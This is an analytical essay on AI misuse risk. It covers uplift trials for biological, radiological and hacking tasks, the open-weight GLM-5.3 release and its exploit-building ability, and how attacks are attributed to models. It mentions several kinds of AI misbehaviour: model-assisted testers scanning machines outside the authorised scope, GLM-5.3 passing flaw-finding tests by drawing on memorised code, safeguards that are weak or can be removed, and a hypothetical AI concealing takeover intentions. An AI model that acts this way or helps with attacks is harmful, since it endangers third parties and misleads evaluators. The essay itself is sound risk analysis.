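Gupta and colleagues ran a much bigger desk study and found that the model added less. They asked 527 non-experts to write chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack plans, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some people planned from scratch with it, and others used it to improve a plan they had already written. The researchers decided in advance to call an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that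 the model no longer met it.

In biology, the specialists rated 19% of the sampled material as expert level, yet the study found no material uplift. Both results can be true because people may find equally good material without the model. However, a rule that requires both comparisons to succeed will miss some real effects.

### Why benchmarks, desk studies and laboratories disagree

A benchmark usually tests a model by itself, with questions that specialists wrote. A novice has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices with access to them scored 25%.

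Laboratory work also requires manual skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique. Many participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong.

The models did worst in the second core task, the only one in which the internet group had the higher success rate. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems, which is a reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeated the trial today, though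 better advice would not supply the manual skill.

Results also depend on how researchers score success. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while Hong and colleagues' main endpoint required success in three hard tasks. A model could help people do better on most of the steps, and still almost none of them would finish.

Romero-Severson and colleagues' pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared five people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with five who had only the internet. Three people in the first group completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one in the second. If the model made no difference, chance would divide four successes at least this unevenly about half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for a significant result and treat it mainly as a lesson in how to design such trials, although it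 is sometimes read as evidence that laboratory uplift is large.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the Active Site trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Gupta and colleagues' biology result is a partial exception, since writing a plan is also desk work. If the pattern holds, the laboratory results are a poor guide to software attacks, which need no manual skill.

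### A trial with penetration testers

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, people whom organisations authorise to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The study paired them by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running inside a programming agent. The other member could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

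The testers with the model averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, and those without it averaged 27. The model user scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 trials. Thirteen of the 20 model users found weaknesses in the network's internal machines, compared with three of the 20 testers without the model, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 24 to 76, ignoring the pairing). A trial of 40 people can give a clear answer when the effect is this large and the task is neither trivial nor almost impossible.

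The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without the model. The model alone scored 76, above the average for the people who used it, but it never got into an internal machine. A person and the model together got further into the network, although Yu and colleagues ran the model alone only once.

The model also led to more mistakes that could cause harm. Fifteen of its 20 users attacked or scanned machines outside the area they were allowed to test, compared with two of the participants without the model. On a real network, some of those machines might belong to someone else. An estimate that assumes harm comes only from malicious users would leave out such mistakes.

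The control group had no AI at all, so this result does not show how much DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added beyond the models that people could already download. It also does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because the testers' skills are useful to both and the trial stopped before anyone repaired a weakness or used one to do damage.

### Comparing a new open model with an old one

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with the right comparison for measuring marginal risk. Before publishing the weights of its model Beam, the company gave Beam to ten novices and Kimi K3, an existing open model, to another ten. Each person had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task, and a specialist scored the plans.

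The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If that person had swapped groups with a Beam user who scored zero, and had still scored 56, the averages would have been 6.0 for Beam and 1.0 for Kimi K3.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group without a model. The scores suggest that the task was too hard for nearly everyone, in which case the trial could not have detected a moderate difference between the two models. The trial is slight evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, and Reflection also relied on other tests.

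### Trials that go out of date

Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR, which evaluates AI models and helped with the trial, argues that developers cannot run a study this long for every release. It recommends a trial about every six months, which would show how far to trust the quicker tests in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of some leading biology benchmarks, but it took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year. METR expects later trials to take less time to prepare, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

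METR limits this proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a closed model, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but if the weights are open, the result would come too late for that.

The lag between closed and open models offers a partial solution. If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, as AISI measured for security tasks, researchers could test a closed model as soon as it appears and have a result before an open equivalent exists. They would need the developer to switch off the model's safeguards, as in the Active Site trial, because people can remove an open model's refusals. They would also need a laboratory and participants ready. Even then, users might later retrain the open model for a particular purpose and get more out of it than the trial had shown.

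### From uplift to expected harm

An uplift trial estimates how much a model changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. To turn this into harm, an analyst needs three more numbers. A simple version is

expected harm per year = *N* × *a* × *s* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of people with a motive, *a* is the chance that each of them makes an attempt in a given year, *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds and *D* is the average damage from a success.

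Suppose 10,000 people would like to break into a certain kind of company. Each year 5% of them try and 4% of the attempts succeed, which makes 20 break-ins. A trial then shows that a new model doubles the chance of success.

| Assumption | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of success changes | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Twice as many people also try, because it has become easier | 20 | 80 | 60 |
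| An older open model had already raised the chance of success to 7% | 35 | 40 | 5 |

The same trial result is consistent with all three rows. The number of people who try is especially hard to measure. In a survey that asked people whether they planned an attack, a few false answers could outnumber the true ones, as they could in surveys of defensive gun use.

The success rate in a trial isn't quite *s* either. Active Site supplied a working laboratory, and the tasks didn't include obtaining materials, so a real attempt could fail in ways that no participant experienced. The rules also stopped participants from asking other people for help, which a real attacker could do. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also mislead. In the internet group, the rates for the three core tasks multiply to about 1%, but 6.6% of participants completed all three, because those who succeeded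 in one task were more likely to succeed in the others.

For a net effect, the analyst has to do the same for defenders.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is a rare attempt to connect a trial result to harm. Forecasters judged that if a future version of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This would follow, for example, if the people a model helps accounted for a quarter of the original risk and their share rose fivefold, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. This judgement about a hypothetical result gives only a relative increase. Doubling a very small probability may still leave it very small, although the damage from an outbreak could be enormous.

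### Do experts matter more than novices?

Critics of novice trials argue that people with some training are more dangerous because they know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and may have only one obstacle left for a model to remove. They should also benefit sooner than novices as models improve, so they may have been getting dangerous help for years before novices succeed in a trial. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists working on its weapons.

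The reply is that there are far more novices. In this invented example, both groups are equally unlikely to try a very difficult attack.

| | Novices | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts in 1,000 years | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.2% | 30% |
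| Added successes in 1,000 years | 10 | 2 |

Novices account for most of the added harm here, even though 99.8% of their attempts fail. If their chance of success rose from only 0.01% to 0.02%, they would add just one success and the specialists would matter more. No feasible trial could distinguish these cases. When nobody in a group of *n* people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For a group of 76 that is 4%, or 40 times the higher starting rate of 0.1%.

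The critics are right that a trial in which novices fail does not show that a model is safe, but estimates still need evidence on novices as well as experts. Trials of experts are harder to run. METR points out that experts are difficult to recruit, and that success is difficult to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, which adds noise to a small trial. Researchers can reduce that noise by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order. Each expert then serves as their own comparison, provided that the tasks are equally hard and doing the first doesn't make the second easier.

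## Attributing attacks to a released model

A trial shows what a model can add in a test, but finding out what a release has done in the world requires attribution, which means linking real attacks to the model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a good case because prominent people predicted that such a release would cause serious harm, and others then looked for it.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, saying that the model had nearly caught up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at identifying software flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report the company's own results. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5 at turning known flaws into working exploits, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. In a timed test of the same skill,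 GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while selected partners tested the model and the company strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai said the model would benefit defenders, and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have the tools that closed laboratories give only to chosen organisations. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

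On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with security skills at or near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports the warning and gives a reason to doubt it. In July the American and British AI institutes tested another leading open model, Kimi K3, on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes. GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, so the July result is now less reassuring about open models.

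The weights came out in late August. On 17 September CAISI published its assessment, which Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises: the model was the most capable open-weight model for security work so far, about four months behind the American frontier. (Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag.)

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors but could also benefit defenders. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, did so in 56. If both had 410 attempts, the rates are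 12.2% and 13.7%, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of Mythos Preview to 3 points in favour of GLM-5.3. The interval should probably be wider, because the 410 attempts were spread over 41 tasks, presumably ten at each, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

Two more of Anthropic's results, which Blanco also reports, suggest a real change from earlier open models. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 took full control of how the program ran in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In another test, with less than an hour of an expert's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. Fasano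 and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

These results are compatible with Z.ai's announcement. One puts GLM-5.3 almost level with a Mythos model and the other puts it well behind, but Z.ai compared it with the newer Mythos 5 and Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview. ExploitBench scores also include credit for partial success, so a model can score 54.4% overall and still build a complete exploit in only 12% of attempts.

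The security company Irregular tested the published weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had memorised contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. These tests may therefore overstate how many new flaws a model would find for an attacker or a defender.

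### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*, a newsletter about open models, had taken the worry seriously. In April, his post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called an open model at Mythos's level a more nuanced case than earlier alarms, because the danger to computer systems was more tangible. By 6 October, he thought the predictions of serious harm would probably prove wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and had been available to download for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the scale of the danger. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then. Lambert also noted that closed models were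 behind most of the documented attacks, but acknowledged that a real answer would take years.

He was arguing mainly against predictions of catastrophe. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Anthropic's September report claimed only that the release gave attackers more capability. A quiet month is much better evidence against a disaster than against a modest rise in attacks.

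A run of bad news followed, and people soon called it "Black October". Researchers disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, including one named PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform for storing and sharing code. On the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong. Four days later the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and investigators suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

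In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he "largely" stood by his earlier view, but that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now expected the software industry to be forced into expensive changes in how it works, and thought his earlier word "fine" understated this for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had soberly described a new era of instability. But he wrote that the problems had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure was still working. He took a report that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was responding.

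One of Lambert's examples was an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from any Firefox user who visited. He accepted that such an exploit could have serious consequences, but a criminal would still have to get victims to the site. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can remove a difficult step, but not how often that step was what stopped attackers.

The October disclosures are weak evidence about the effect of releasing GLM-5.3. A disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, and that person may have been a defender using a closed model. Many of the disclosures would probably have come out in October even if Z.ai had kept the weights private. The Binance theft was an actual attack, but as Lambert notes, cryptocurrency companies have a long history of thefts.

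### Why known cases over-represent closed models

When Anthropic's screening of its closed models catches an attacker, the company can publish the case. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out that nobody screens the use of a downloaded model. A model running on an attacker's own machine also leaves no record with its developer. To link it to an attack, investigators need other evidence, such as files the attacker left behind, a server seized by police, or logs from a company that rented the model to the attacker. Even then, they may recover only an exploit that the model wrote, with nothing to show where it came from. This difference in records is part of the reason most documented attacks involved closed models.

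Monitoring may also affect which models attackers choose. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers who used closed models took a serious risk even if they got past the safeguards, because the logs could later expose their methods, goals and targets. He thinks this deterred many of them from using AI agents in earnest. An attacker can avoid this risk by running a capable open model on eight specialised chips in a warehouse. Saxe expects criminals to start selling private access to such models, as they already do with malware.

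If Saxe is right, a strong open model can increase the number of attacks while reducing the number that anyone hears about. In this invented example, developers and investigators identify 30% of the attacks that use closed models but only 5% of those that use open ones.

| | Year before the open release | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using closed models | 100 | 40 |
| Attacks using open models | 0 | 80 |
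| All attacks using AI | 100 | 120 |
| Known attacks using closed models | 30 | 12 |
| Known attacks using open models | 0 | 4 |
| All known attacks using AI | 30 | 16 |

In this example, attacks rise by a fifth after the release, but known attacks fall by almost half. Closed models then account for 12 of the 16 known attacks but only 40 of the 120 actual ones. An analyst who knew that investigators detect 30% of closed-model attacks and 5% of open-model attacks could recover the true numbers (12 ÷ 0.30 = 40 and 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80). But nobody has a good estimate of the detection rate for open models, and the result depends heavily on it. If the rate were 10% instead of 5%, the same four known cases would represent 40 attacks instead of 80.

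The deterrence Saxe describes is hard to measure because deterred attacks never happen. It doesn't work on everyone, since Saxe cites Anthropic's accounts of attackers who used Claude despite the monitoring. Running a very large model privately also takes money and skill. One reader of the essay was surprised that attackers had not taken up DeepSeek's earlier V4 models as they had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and suggested that the difficulty of running them might be the reason. Saxe wants defenders to adopt AI faster, including the best closed models, even if some attackers then get access to those as well. He does not conclude that governments should suppress open models.

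Researchers do sometimes trace attacks to open tools. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios mentions the case alongside the announcement, but the attack can't have used the published weights of GLM-5.3, which were not yet available. The term "open-source agent" may also refer only to the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, which can be connected to a closed model. Anyone counting attacks that used open models would need to know which model the agents were running.

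### The comparison with gun tracing

American police who recover a gun can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to trace it. The bureau uses the serial number to follow the gun from its manufacturer to a dealer and the first buyer. Enough traces can show that one shop first sold an unusual number of crime guns. But traced guns are not a random sample, so a shop's share of them may differ from its share of all crime guns.

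A trace also doesn't show what would have happened without the dealer. Suppose the bureau correctly traces 300 guns used in crimes to one dealer, but 250 of the offenders would have bought a gun somewhere else and committed the same crimes if that dealer had never opened. In that case, the dealer increased the number of crimes by 50.

An attack that used a released model might have happened without the release. Suppose investigators prove that attackers used GLM-5.3 in ten break-ins, and that seven of these would have gone ahead with an older open model or a closed one. The release then caused three. Capability tests can help an analyst judge which three. If an attack depended on the kind of program takeover that GLM-5.2 failed at in every attempt, the attacker probably could not have used GLM-5.2 instead. If the attacker only wanted convincing emails, many older models would have been good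 enough.

The method used to trace guns works poorly for released models. Guns have serial numbers and licensed dealers must keep records of their sales, whereas every copy of a model's weights is identical. An investigator may be able to establish which model an attacker used, but usually not where that copy came from.

### How much a quiet period shows

It is possible to calculate how far the absence of known attacks should lower an estimate of harm. Let π be the probability, before looking, that the release is harmful. If it is harmful, it causes λ serious attacks a month, and investigators publicly attribute a share *q* of them to the model. If attacks happen independently of each other, the chance of seeing no attributed attack in *t* months is *e*^(−λ*qt*). Assuming that nobody would blame a harmless release by mistake, Bayes' rule gives

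probability of harm after the quiet period = π*e*^(−λ*qt*) ÷ [π*e*^(−λ*qt*) + 1 − π].

Lambert wrote about 1.3 months after the weights came out. Suppose a harmful release would cause one serious attack a month and investigators attribute one in five. The chance of a quiet period that long is then *e*^(−0.26), or about 77%. Someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of harm at

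0.5 × 0.77 ÷ (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks and the share that investigators attribute.

| Serious attacks a month, if harmful | Share attributed | Chance of 1.3 quiet months | Probability of harm, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 94% | 48% |
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 77% | 44% |
| 1 | All | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 7% | 7% |

Lambert was therefore right to count the quiet month as evidence against predictions of disaster. If GLM-5.3 had been causing ten serious attacks a month, somebody would very probably have traced one to it. But the quiet month has little bearing on Anthropic's claim, because a release that caused one serious attack a month could easily have gone a month without anyone tracing an attack to it.

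Delays weaken the evidence further. Attackers need time to set up a new model and plan an attack, and investigators need time to work out what happened. If these delays total a month, only 0.3 of the 1.3 months counts as evidence, and the probability of harm stays above 48%.

Waiting longer would help, but slowly. If there were one attack a month and one in five were attributed, it would take 11 months without an attributed attack to bring the probability down from 50% to 10%. GLM-5.3 will not stay the best open model for that long. Lambert and Brand mention that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due by 4 November, less than three months after Z.ai's announcement. Once attackers can choose a better open model, there may be no attacks with GLM-5.3 simply because they have switched.

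Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can afford to wait and see whether criminals do much damage with open models, because hackers already attack hundreds of people every day and society could recover from even billions of dollars in further damage. It says a superintelligent AI planning a takeover is different because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. The argument is reasonable for harms that people can see and recover from, but attributing those harms to a model may take time. If there is one attack a month and one in five is attributed, the average wait for the first attributed attack is five months. If only one in twenty is attributed, the average wait is 20 months. A government could then change its policy on future releases, but nobody could recall the weights already released.

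These probabilities also cover only the harm GLM-5.3 caused, not the break-ins it prevented, which people are even less likely to hear about.

### Observations that would move the estimate further

An observation should change the estimate according to how much more likely it is if the release is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose the October disclosures had a 60% chance of happening if GLM-5.3 was harmful and a 50% chance if it was not. They are then 1.2 times as likely in the harmful case, so the estimate rises from 44% to 48%, which cancels most of the effect of the quiet month.

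A well-documented attack would change the estimate much more. Suppose police seize a server and find that GLM-5.3 wrote the exploit behind a serious break-in, and testers confirm that older open models can't write one like it. If such a discovery has a 10% chance when the release is harmful and a 1% chance when it is harmless, because investigators sometimes make mistakes, it raises the estimated probability that the release is harmful from 44% to 89%.

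Companies that investigate break-ins could get more reliable evidence by taking a random sample of them and looking equally hard for traces of open and closed models in each one than by waiting for a famous case. This would not find models that leave no trace, but it would remove the bias toward counting closed models, whose use shows up in developers' logs. If investigators found no sign of an open model in 100 break-ins, the share of break-ins with detectable open-model use would probably be below about 3%. Investigators could also estimate how much they miss by staging attacks with known models and checking how many they identify correctly.

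Saxe's forecast of a criminal market for private access to open models can also be checked. A thriving market would show that attackers want such models and will pay for privacy, but not how many extra attacks succeed. If no such market appeared, that would weaken the case that monitoring had been holding attackers back, unless most attackers were running the models themselves.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper et al., Harvard Belfer Center, 15 October) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. These are better than predicting that a release will be a "disaster" or "fine", words whose meaning people can adjust afterwards. But they can't be tested until such an attack happens, and terrorism is only a small part of the harm a model like GLM-5.3 might do.

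An analyst could write similar predictions about ordinary crime, each with a deadline and a probability under each hypothesis. For example, the analyst could predict that by June 2027, investigators will attribute a major theft to a criminal group that had no exploit specialists and used GLM-5.3 to write the exploit. Suppose the analyst gives this a 40% chance if the release is harmful and 10% if it is harmless. An initial 44% probability of harm would then rise to about 76% if the prediction came true and fall to about 34% if it did not.

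## Checking who funds and controls the evidence

Much of the evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, which published the model, and Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with it. Anyone who uses their figures has to decide how much to trust a company with a stake in the results. Firearm researchers have had the same difficulty with each other's work. Congress has also limited the money and data available to them.

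### The Dickey Amendment

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded research on gun injuries. Representative Jay Dickey accused the agency of pursuing an "emotional antigun agenda". In 1996 Congress adopted his budget amendment barring the CDC from using injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

The amendment did not forbid research, but Congress also directed the CDC to spend $2.6 million on traumatic brain injuries, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun research the year before (Schwartz 2019, *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*). This instruction was in a committee report and had no legal force, but the agency risked political trouble by ignoring it. CDC officials later told government auditors that they had read the amendment as a ban on advocacy only. They had limited gun research anyway, because they had lost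 the money once and knew they could lose more.

In PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*, Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre at the time, describes the amendment as a warning: "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." He also says legislators saw it as a compromise that saved the rest of the centre's work. The CDC kept funding some gun studies until 1999, when Rosenberg lost his job and the funding collapsed.

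Publications on firearm violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012, according to HuffPost. The amendment may not have caused all of the decline. Gun deaths had fallen from about 38,000 in 1991 to about 29,000 a year by 2003, which may have reduced interest in the subject. Some federal funding for gun studies also continued through the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. Criminal-justice research concentrates on deterrence and investigation, and public-health research on prevention, so the cut changed which questions researchers studied as well as how many studies they published.

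Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the rest of the health department in 2011. It kept the Dickey Amendment in place but acknowledged in 2018 that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence, and for 2020 it provided $25 million, split between the CDC and NIH. Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020) reports that this was half of what Democrats had wanted.

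The funding is still insecure. The White House budget office froze the CDC's share in 2025 and released it on 20 August, according to *Senate and House committees reject plan to eliminate CDC Injury Center*. House Republicans proposed ending the funding for 2026, but the final law kept it. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill that would end it for 2027, as the gun-control group Giffords reports in *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026).

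Opponents of the funding also complain of bias. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, in America's 1st Freedom, argues that the CDC gives grants to researchers with a history of campaigning for gun control, and that much of their work is of dubious value.

### The Tiahrt restrictions

The Tiahrt Amendments, which date from 2003, stop the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) from releasing its gun-trace records, except for law enforcement and national security. Unlike the Dickey Amendment, which Congress has to renew every year, they are permanent.

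Before 2003, ATF gave researchers gun trace data under contract, but withheld it for five years to protect investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2009) describes a finding from that period that about 1,020 dealers, or 1.2% of the total, accounted for more than half of all traces to dealers in 1998. Some of the cities then suing the gun industry used analyses of trace data as evidence. Supporters of the later restrictions on releasing the data, including ATF and the largest police union, argued that dealers' records should stay confidential and that disclosure could compromise investigations. A coalition of 210 mayors wanted Congress to repeal the restrictions.

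Since 2008 the law has expressly allowed ATF to publish aggregate statistics, but these can't show whether a particular dealer is unusual. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) would require ATF to publish a yearly list of the 200 dealers with the most traces, but without sales figures the list couldn't show this either. Twenty-five traced guns would be 5% of sales for a dealer who sold 500 guns and 0.05% for one who sold 50,000.

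The restrictions did much less damage to research on right-to-carry laws, because the FBI's crime figures are public. That may be one reason researchers have studied carry laws so intensively.

### A coding error in shared data

In 2003 the *Stanford Law Review* published a critique of Lott's work by Ayres and Donohue, together with a reply, *Confirming "More Guns, Less Crime"*. Plassmann and Whitley (2003) used new county data up to 2000 in the reply and reported that murder fell by 1.5% to 2.3% for each year a carry law was in force. Lott had worked on the reply but took his name off it after an editing dispute with the journal.

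Lott's team shared the data with their opponents. Ayres and Donohue (2003), in *The Latest Misfires in Support of the More Guns, Less Crime Hypothesis*, found several mistakes in it. The model adjusted for regional crime trends with a variable that was supposed to equal the calendar year. For Pennsylvania's counties, it was correct in 1996 but zero for the next four years. Alaska had a similar error. For Massachusetts, the variable showing whether the state had a carry law was blank in 1999 and 2000, when it should have been zero.

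With the errors in place, the simplest version of the model showed statistically significant falls in murder, rape and robbery. After Ayres and Donohue corrected them, the only significant changes were increases in property crime, car theft and larceny. According to Mother Jones' *Double Barreled Double Standards*, the corrected estimates for murder, rape and robbery were still negative but no longer distinguishable from zero, so Ayres and Donohue went too far when they wrote that the results were "completely reversed".

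PJ Media's *More Trouble for John Lott?* reproduces a statement in which Whitley responded that "the basic results are not fragile" and that minor coding errors would not undermine them. Lott at first called the alleged errors irrelevant to the larger debate. He later accepted that they existed but called them minor, and posted a corrected table in which the falls in violent crime were still significant. Mother Jones, which was openly hostile to Lott, found that the new table left out a step called clustering, which the original paper had used. Pennsylvania's 67 counties all have the same state law, so they are not 67 independent tests of it. Clustering allows for this, usually by widening the margin of error, and without it a result can look significant when it is not.

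James Lindgren, a law professor who had criticised Lott over another matter, thought it very unlikely that anyone had miscoded the data on purpose. He pointed out that Lott had put his data online, which people who miscode data on purpose don't usually do.

Lott's critics have made mistakes too. In 2011 Abhay Aneja, Donohue and Alexandria Zhang could not reproduce some of the National Research Council's estimates, and suggested that the data Lott had supplied were flawed. In *Did John Lott Provide Bad Data to the NRC?*, Moody, Lott and Marvell showed that the critics had run the wrong version of the model. Aneja and his co-authors acknowledged the error, but Moody and colleagues complained that the critics never made clear that they no longer had a reason to doubt the data.

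### Who holds the evidence on AI

Developers of closed models have the best records of how people use AI, and outsiders mostly see what the developers choose to publish. Like ATF, these developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Logs contain customers' private work, and publishing them could teach attackers how to avoid detection. Aggregate figures would carry less risk. A developer could publish how many accounts it bans for hacking each month, along with the total number of accounts, since a rise in bans may only mean that the service has more customers.

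Nobody has equivalent records for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to weigh the harms and benefits of releasing them.

Each of the main companies in the debate gains from some answers more than others.

| Company | What it stands to gain | Evidence it controls | Position to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers who might otherwise use open models | Claude's usage logs and most Glasswing records | GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do |
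| OpenAI | Customers for its closed models, and users for gpt-oss | ChatGPT's usage logs and its retrained versions of gpt-oss | Publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier |
| Nvidia | Chip sales to anyone who trains or runs a model | Its own sales records | The United States should develop more open models |
| Z.ai | Users and acceptance abroad | The choice of tests it reports at launch | GLM-5.3 would benefit defenders |

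These interests don't always favor one side. Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers, so it gains from more AI of any kind. OpenAI has published an open model and warned about other companies' open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Z.ai's product director has said the company publishes its weights partly so that people abroad will accept its models. It also repeats one anonymous source's claim that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby the US government to ban open-weight models. That claim is weak evidence against any particular company.

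Governments also hold evidence and may keep it secret. An intelligence agency might know which models foreign hackers use but keep quiet to protect its sources. CAISI does not publish its programming test, which prevents developers from tuning their models to it but also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Governments also have their own interests. Uren reports that in July 2026 American officials threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions, while Beijing was considering export limits on open models.

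### How much an interest should count

An interest can affect which tests a company runs, which results it publishes and how it describes them. It doesn't make the results false. Suppose a disinterested tester reports harm for 90% of harmful releases and 10% of harmless ones. A competitor is quicker to see harm, and reports it for 98% of harmful releases and 40% of harmless ones. For a reader who starts with even odds, the probability that the release is harmful becomes

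| | Disinterested tester | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| After a report of harm | 90% | 71% |
| After a report of no harm | 10% | 3% |

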